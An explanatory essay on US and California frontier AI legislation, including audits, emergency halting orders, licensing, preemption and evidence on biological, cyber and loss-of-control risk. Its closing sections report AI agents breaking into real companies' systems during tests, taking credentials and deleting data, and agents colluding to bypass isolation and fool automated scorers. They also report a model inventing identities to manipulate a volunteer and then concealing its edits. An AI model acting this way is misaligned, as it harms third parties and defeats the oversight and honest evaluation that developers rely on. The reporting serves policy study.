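Suppose three developers publish their protocols. Two of them test for biological dangers after removing the model's refusals, and the third tests only the finished product. Outside researchers notice the difference. Over the next two years, the third developer reports several incidents that the missing test would probably have predicted. Legislators then have good reason to require the test, and they know two developers already run it.

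*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by informing later policy. The published protocols let researchers compare companies, but incident reports will be less informative, because a developer usually has to report a stolen or escaped model only if somebody dies or is injured. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near-collisions, which are much more common than crashes, whereas California will mostly hear about AI incidents that have already hurt someone.

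Verification is the other weakness. Because the legislature removed the audits from SB 53, the state depends heavily on employees to reveal when a developer's public account is wrong.

Supporters of stricter duties reply that the decisive evidence may be a disaster. A few years without one reveal little about the risk of such a rare event. After five quiet years, a legislator could not confidently tell whether the chance of a catastrophe had been 5 percent a year or 1 percent. Five years would pass without one about 77 percent of the time at the higher risk and about 95 percent of the time at the lower.

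Tests and near misses are more informative, but legislators also have to act on them in time. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the federal government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues thought society had only a fraction of those nine years to settle the rules for AI. They were unsure whether those who feared the most extreme risks were right, but wrote that if so, the consequences of inaction would be extremely severe.

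By November 2026, California was considering its next step. Singer and colleagues report that models had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission, so risks once considered hypothetical had become documented concerns. They recommend stronger evaluation of models, better information about serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group, also contributed to this report and now works at Anthropic, which must comply with SB 53.

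On November 18, California published recommendations that included baseline safety standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If the legislature adopts them, developers will no longer decide alone how much safety is enough. The recommendations came less than fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, but they have not become law, so it is still unclear whether disclosure will lead to binding standards or only to more reports.

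### The case for leaving it to Congress

The California Democrats in Congress who opposed SB 1047 are awkward early examples of people who think Washington should write the rules. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, criticised the bill as a threat to innovation and the American AI industry, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought the science of testing models was too immature for California to make tests compulsory, and noted that NIST, the federal standards institute, was still working on its guidance. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, worried about small businesses and entrepreneurs.

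Lofgren and Khanna joined six colleagues in asking Newsom to veto the bill. Most of these objections were to the bill's provisions and would have applied to a federal law with the same text. Pelosi even wanted California to pass a law that could serve as a national model.

Later supporters of preemption objected more directly to state regulation, often complaining about conflicting rules. Legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills across most states in 2024, and a company that offers one model nationwide could eventually face dozens of different definitions and deadlines.

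The frontier safety laws conflict little so far. A developer can usually satisfy both New York and California by meeting New York's shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois also requires an audit, which neither of the other states forbids. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* recommends that states adopt matching laws as a route to a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI would prefer a federal framework, but its willingness to accept similar state laws suggests that it finds the existing differences tolerable.

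The national security argument is stronger. Federal officials can use classified information about weapons and foreign spies to judge how dangerous a model is, and most state officials cannot. That is a good reason for the federal government to test models, but a weaker reason to stop a state from making a company publish its safety plan.

The federal government also needs people to do the testing. In June 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) put the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at $15 million. Trahan and Obernolte proposed raising it to $100 million and letting the center pay technical experts more than usual federal salaries.

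Supporters of a national rule also appeal to interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses this language in its title. Companies are unlikely to build a different model for each state, so California's rules can affect people in Texas who have no vote in California.

Courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed nothing on the subject. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though producers in other states raise almost all the pork Californians eat. After that decision, a company that wants to get rid of SB 53 may have a better chance in Congress than in court.

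### The states' answer

State legislators answered that Congress had not acted. Legal Dive reported that after the veto of SB 1047, Wiener blamed "Congress's continuing paralysis" for leaving AI companies without binding restrictions. Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026.

Bommasani and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They wanted states to align their rules to spare companies unnecessary work, and to leave room for federal action that protected consumers about as well as state law did. On that view, state law is a reasonable substitute until Congress passes such a measure.

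State laws also give Congress something to copy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories whose results could guide a federal law. It also finds that the strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones, which resembled what companies already did, became law. Congress can therefore learn from the states how disclosure works, but it can learn much less about a bar on unsafe releases, because no state has tried one.

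### From a moratorium to a federal trade

In 2025, House Republicans tried to displace state AI laws without creating comparable federal duties. They added to a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state laws that limited or regulated AI. Senators discussed shortening it to five years, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Senate was less united than the vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium there, also voted to remove it once the five-year compromise had collapsed.

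In December 2025, President Donald Trump tried instead to curb state AI laws by executive order. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, partly on interstate commerce grounds. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered burdensome, and called for Congress to pass a national framework. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

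The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 offered the states more in return for preemption. Trahan's office said it would turn the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into national standards that state attorneys general would help enforce. For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people used AI, and victims could still bring product liability claims. Preemption would then expire, so that Congress had to revisit the subject.

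The federal duties would have been stricter than the state ones in some respects. Large developers would have had to hire licensed verifiers to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. They would also have had to report certain incidents even if nobody had been hurt, so officials would have learned of some of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out. But in most cases, a 15-day deadline for incident reports would have replaced the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois.

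A model's development is also hard to separate from its use. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example, a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required them to train the model differently might not. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

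The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption clause. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still criticised the preemption clause, and objected that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report a violation.

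The July summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan is ambiguous about existing state laws. It describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", and the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, also writes that the federal framework would take precedence over new state laws. But the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. If the ban applies only to future laws, Illinois can start its audits in 2028 as planned. If it applies to existing laws too, the three states lose the main duties they fought over. The summary mentions no three-year limit, so the clause may be narrower than the one in the June draft but last much longer.

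### A floor or a ceiling

By the autumn of 2026, much of the dispute was about whether federal law should be a floor, which would let states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would prevent them from doing so.

Stan reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. Public Knowledge signed the letter two months after endorsing a bill that would stop states from adding some duties that a floor would allow. In November, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would reportedly leave stronger state laws in force.

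A ceiling gives companies more certainty, but it can block stronger state protections. When Congress required that single sentence on each cigarette packet, it also barred states from requiring any other health warning there. A floor would have let South Dakota require its skull and crossbones, but packets would have differed between states. For frontier AI, a floor should be less of a burden as long as states ask mainly for reports and audits, since a developer can file an extra report without changing its model. The burden would grow if states began to set conflicting technical standards for the models themselves.

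The Senate negotiators and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors disagreed about state law, but both wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model.

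## The case for giving government the power to stop a model

SB 53 leaves the most important safety decision, whether to release a model, with the developer. A company might promise in its protocol never to release a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. If its next model can do that and a rival is about to launch, the company can rewrite the promise, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards. As long as it makes no false statements, it has probably complied with the law.

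The maximum fine does little to change this. It is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the leading developers earn far more.

Some advocates therefore want officials to set the safety standard and have the power to stop a model that fails it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, argued in December 2026 that developers would not fix the problem themselves. He said they knew their products could be catastrophically dangerous but mostly skipped basic safety practices because they feared falling behind, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

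### What the coalition asked the Senate for

In their September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding government standards, which were their main demand. They also called for a federal floor and for independent evaluators to examine models before companies deployed them, even internally.

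The groups complained that the companies' voluntary steps "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wrote that neither the public nor legislators could tell whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. They cited that summer's incidents of models escaping human oversight as a reason to act.

The signatories ranged from the Institute for Family Studies to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which may impress senators who need votes from both parties. But the groups never explicitly asked for a power to halt a model, and a standard can be mandatory and enforceable even if the only penalty is a fine.

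Three days earlier, Senator Adam Schiff had also called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea he described as one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Some large companies had also changed their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by 2026 it backed mandatory audits. Its earlier opposition does not show that it objected to audits in particular, because SB 1047 also barred unsafe releases and carried large penalties. A compliance audit leaves the developer in charge of the release, and a universal duty would bind OpenAI's rivals as well.

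Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommended government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities. The White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. As outside checks gained support, the harder dispute was over what to do when one finds something alarming.

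### Who could stop a model, and why

The proposals differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. The developer can release the model under a system of emergency orders, but not under a licensing system.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who can intervene | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers, for the very largest developers | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
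| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department | Danger, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Catastrophic risk, weighed against the harm of blocking |
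| California AB 1 | Evaluators assigned by the state | Office of Emergency Services | Risks that are too high |
| California SB 27 | Independent evaluators, who verify computing reports | Office of Emergency Services | Regulatory findings that justify limits on computing or internal use |

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, 2026, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a procedure with several stages:

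1. A very large developer hires a private verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed. "Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.
2. The verifier assesses the developer's safeguards, with access to unredacted records at any time.
3. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
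4. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
5. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
6. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there.

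Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. The Secretary could act against any frontier developer, but only the largest would have a verifier inside the company to warn officials. For the others, officials would have to rely more on the developers' own reports.

The bill contains two safety tests, and a model could fail one without failing the other. The verifier judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the Secretary judges whether a catastrophic risk is imminent. A verifier that found the safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent risk could prescribe corrections, but the office's summary mentions no power to hold back the release until the developer made them.

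The word "imminent" is also ambiguous. The U.S. House of Representatives' text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable risk of disaster. Read literally, a risk is "present" if it exists today, even if the disaster is years away. That would give the Secretary very broad power. A court might instead require the disaster to be close, in which case the Secretary might have to wait until an order could no longer prevent it.

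Another problem is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that then collapsed. To guard against this, the bill requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry before it can get a licence. It can lose the licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promoted this approach to verification, applauded the bill. It takes no money from AI companies, but it is not neutral about its own idea.

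Trahan's revised bill keeps the verifiers and the power to block a dangerous model, and it does not override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined this one. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills because it sets no binding safety standards. It therefore meets the coalition's demands on independent evaluation and state law, but not its main demand.

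### Government testers under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to what the coalition wanted, and it backs its government standards with a power to block releases. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use, so the testers would not depend on developers for their fees.

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, described a narrower emergency power. In her office's announcement, she said it would be "targeted" at models that posed "a serious and immediate danger". Her office promised due process in the announcement but did not explain how a developer could appeal.

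According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let the Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could probably halt a model without the evaluators or standards that are meant to inform the decision. That might still be better than having no power during those months, but a hasty or politically motivated order would also be hardest to check in that period.

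Some researchers fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Testing each model might not help much if its successor arrived before the testers had finished. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could therefore require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grew, or on the inputs to development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

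Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because officials can count chips. People disagree about how to measure capabilities, and a model may improve much faster at programming than at biology.

Hashim and colleagues, who openly favour strong regulation, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal bills. In early December it was the only one with sponsors from both parties, and its only Republican sponsor was Celeste Maloy of Utah.

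### Licensing and shutdown orders

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system in which independent verifiers examine advanced models and developers cannot release them without approval.

The main advantage of licensing is that officials do not have to prove an emergency. The developer holds most of the evidence about its model, and licensing gives it a strong reason to hand that evidence over. With emergency orders, officials have to notice the danger first.

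The main drawback of licensing is that an overworked or hostile regulator can block a model by doing nothing. The Food and Drug Administration usually aims to review a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and a frontier developer may want to release several models in that time. Congress could make approval automatic if the regulator missed a deadline, but then an understaffed regulator would let through dangerous models that licensing is supposed to stop.

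Kill-switch bills apply to models that are already running. Congressman Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill in September. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's bill or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

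### Anthropic's draft and the court test

Under the draft bill that Politico published in October 2026, the Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to stop a model. Hashim reports that it would have to petition the court with its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

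The words "without deference" would make a large difference. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Deciding whether an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe requires that kind of prediction. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who may know little about AI would have to make that prediction independently.

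Anthropic's draft also has a threshold of 50 casualties, almost the same number that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use. The threshold makes the government's task harder, because officials would need to convince a judge, before a model had hurt anyone, that it threatened that many people.

Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, was one of the draft's angriest critics. He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. Judges normally weigh the public interest on both sides before granting an injunction, but if a statute names only the harm of blocking, a judge may give that harm more weight. The omission matters less than it first appears, because the model's danger would be the government's whole reason for going to court.

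Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. His argument is strongest on state law, because the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The draft might also have made federal action harder, depending on how many of the government's existing powers it left in place.

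Other critics worried about the evaluators, who could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counted as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected the evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

Anthropic had a reason to prefer a judge. The Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models that June, and a federal judge with life tenure is much harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire. The government already has to go to court to block a merger, and a court may grant a temporary restraining order within a day. But a court cannot recall a model's published weights the way it can break up a merged company years later.

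Even Hashim, who thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety, preferred parts of it to the FRONTIER Act. He praised the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. This was a real concession on state law, but his response on the court test and the evaluators was much vaguer.

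### California's bills to pace development

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new session, legislators introduced two bills that would give the state powers of its own. Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring both. If the bills pass, they will go to Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is the more conventional bill. Large developers would have to assess and address severe dangers before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. The Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

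Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how companies use their computing power. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide it between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research or require a minimum share for reducing risk. It could also delay or limit a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. Before imposing any of these limits, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

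Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would cap the share of computing that goes into self-improvement and require a waiting period before a company could use a new model to train others. The state would review the limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

A developer could easily get around a cap on the share of its chips used for research by adding more chips. A developer with one million chips might use 600,000 of them, or 60 percent, for research. If the state capped the share at 40 percent and the developer then doubled its stock to two million, it could use 800,000 for research and still comply. A cap on the total number of chips used for research would prevent this. Either cap would also depend on developers labeling their experiments honestly, since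 one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

Under SB 27, officials would not need to prove that any one system was dangerous, which is an important advantage over the bills that rely on stopping a particular model. But this also means they could slow down useful research in which nobody had found a problem. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project thinks it is worth moving quickly because full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he admits this is very uncertain.

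### Abuse, delay and lack of expertise

Opponents worry most about political abuse. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model loses money every day the model is off the market, so an official's private threat to stop the model might be enough to make the company change how its chatbot answers questions about the president, or drop a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and time limits would be little help, because there would be no order to challenge. The Reason Foundation had similar fears about the RAISE Act, which gave officials far less power than these bills would.

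Delay can also make people less safe. Hospitals and power companies can use a capable model to find flaws in their software before attackers do. A six-month review by American officials would help criminals if they could use a foreign model in the meantime. A regulator would also need to decide which updates required a new review. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" could include a new feature or the release of a model's weights, if the change called for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

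The government may not know enough to use the power well, because CAISI has a small budget and AI companies can pay higher salaries. An inexperienced regulator could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. The second mistake might be worse than having no regulator, because customers would trust the approval and the developer could cite it in court.

This objection is more damaging to licensing than to emergency orders, because a licensing office has to judge every model, including the harmless ones. Advocates can also answer that a larger budget would help. But the objection is a poor argument for leaving the decision with developers, because their expertise does not remove their financial interest in a release.

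### What happened in June 2026

The Trump administration had already restricted models without any of these bills. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That month, an executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise it.

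The episode supports the opponents' fear of abuse, though it does not prove that abuse occurred. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. Without a published standard or written findings, outsiders could not tell whether the two models were dangerous or the company was out of favour.

But the episode also weakens the case for doing nothing, because the government had this power without a frontier safety law. Export control law gives companies few ways to resist. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. A new statute could therefore give developers more protection than they had in June.

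How much more protection Anthropic would have had depends on the bill. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge before it could block the models. Under a licensing law, officials could have withheld approval from the start, and Anthropic's protection would have depended on whether the law set deadlines and required officials to give reasons.

The original FRONTIER Act would have entitled Anthropic to a stated reason and an expedited hearing, and Congress would have received a copy of the order. Its time limit would have made no difference, since the models were unavailable for only 19 days and a provisional order can last 45. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule covers no other ground, so an official who cited foreign access to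 the technology instead might still have been able to use export controls.

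## Is the danger shown well enough to legislate?

Legislators need some evidence of danger before they give officials the power to stop a model, and officials need evidence that the model is dangerous before they use that power. Since 2024 advocates and opponents have argued mostly about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The evidence on cyberattacks and loss of control is much stronger now than it was in 2024. On biological weapons, a large laboratory trial found no clear effect.

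### What a model adds

Bommasani and colleagues wanted legislators to weigh a model's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond older tools. The most direct way to measure this is an experiment in which researchers give two similar groups the same task, let only one use AI, and compare the results. If both groups do equally well, the model has added nothing, even if its answers look alarming.

A small difference can still matter. Suppose 100 people each attempt an attack over a decade, with a 1 percent chance of success using the internet alone. The expected number of successful attacks is one. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, the expected number would be 1.4. Whether that increase justifies a law depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many an attack would kill, and laboratory studies can't measure either.

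The result also depends on the baseline. An opponent can compare a new model with the open-weight models already available, in which case holding back one company's release may achieve little. But if each of ten successive models made an attack 10 percent easier than the one before, the attack would end up 2.6 times as easy, even though no single step would look alarming. A search engine is therefore the better baseline for deciding whether to have a law at all, and the best available open model is better for deciding whether to block a particular release.

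### Biological weapons

Models do very well on written tests. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. But written tests don't test practical skills such as keeping cells alive, and few researchers had checked whether high scores translate into laboratory skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues called the question understudied in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), citing *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) among other sources.

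Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

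Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, especially growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

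Opponents can fairly cite this trial as evidence that written tests exaggerate the danger. But it used models from mid-2025, which are now badly out of date, and it did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. Studies done on a computer are easier to repeat with new models, but they leave out the manual work that most people in the laboratory failed at. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, gave 57 beginners written questions and programming problems. For now, the biological evidence is a better argument for making developers test their models than for blocking releases.

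### Cyberattack

A search engine is a poor baseline for cyberattacks because an AI agent can carry out an attack as well as describe one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests whether models can break into simulated networks called "cyber ranges". AISI estimates that one range, which requires 32 steps, would take a human professional about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished it in six of ten. The newer version also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

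AI models mostly give attackers more labour. Skilled attackers are scarce, and a model that does a professional's work can run in many copies at once. But the cyber ranges contained no live defenders, so the results apply to weakly protected networks and may not apply to a large bank. The results also cover only the attacker's side, and a cyber range cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same models.

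### Loss of control

The marginal-risk test is least useful for loss of control because almost anything a model does in this category is new. Search engines, for example, do not break into companies on their own. Researchers instead ask whether AI agents have the means, motive and opportunity to escape human control.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangers from AI agents, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it robust against serious efforts to stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

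The four companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims partly because it needs good relations with the companies, though it considered those claims neither well supported nor important. The report may therefore be slightly too favorable to them.

By November METR was slightly more worried about Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both opponents and advocates of legislation could cite the review.

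### When models entered real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth, but did not think it worse than the others.
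- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code, which ran on 15 real systems. The model then used a security company's credentials to enter its database.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

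Anthropic first disclosed the last three cases on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and dated the earliest to April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it had not yet reached the third. Anthropic did not mention in the July account that Opus 4.7 had deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the cases as closer to operational failures, since the models arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had favoured that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the target was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped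 by luck, because it continued in most of the replays. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. It was judging its own product, but its second account is harsher than its first, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

OpenAI's main case was more serious because its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, during cybersecurity tests in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

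METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had test questions that were impossible to solve, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then took part anyway. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

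More cases followed. OpenAI disclosed on August 4 that its models had entered a real website with the same name as a fictional target (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). The next day, Meta said one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model also changed that company's internal systems. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), the model stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real.

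AISI described an incident of its own in its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to its own four cases, not to Mythos 5 in general.

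### What the intrusions prove

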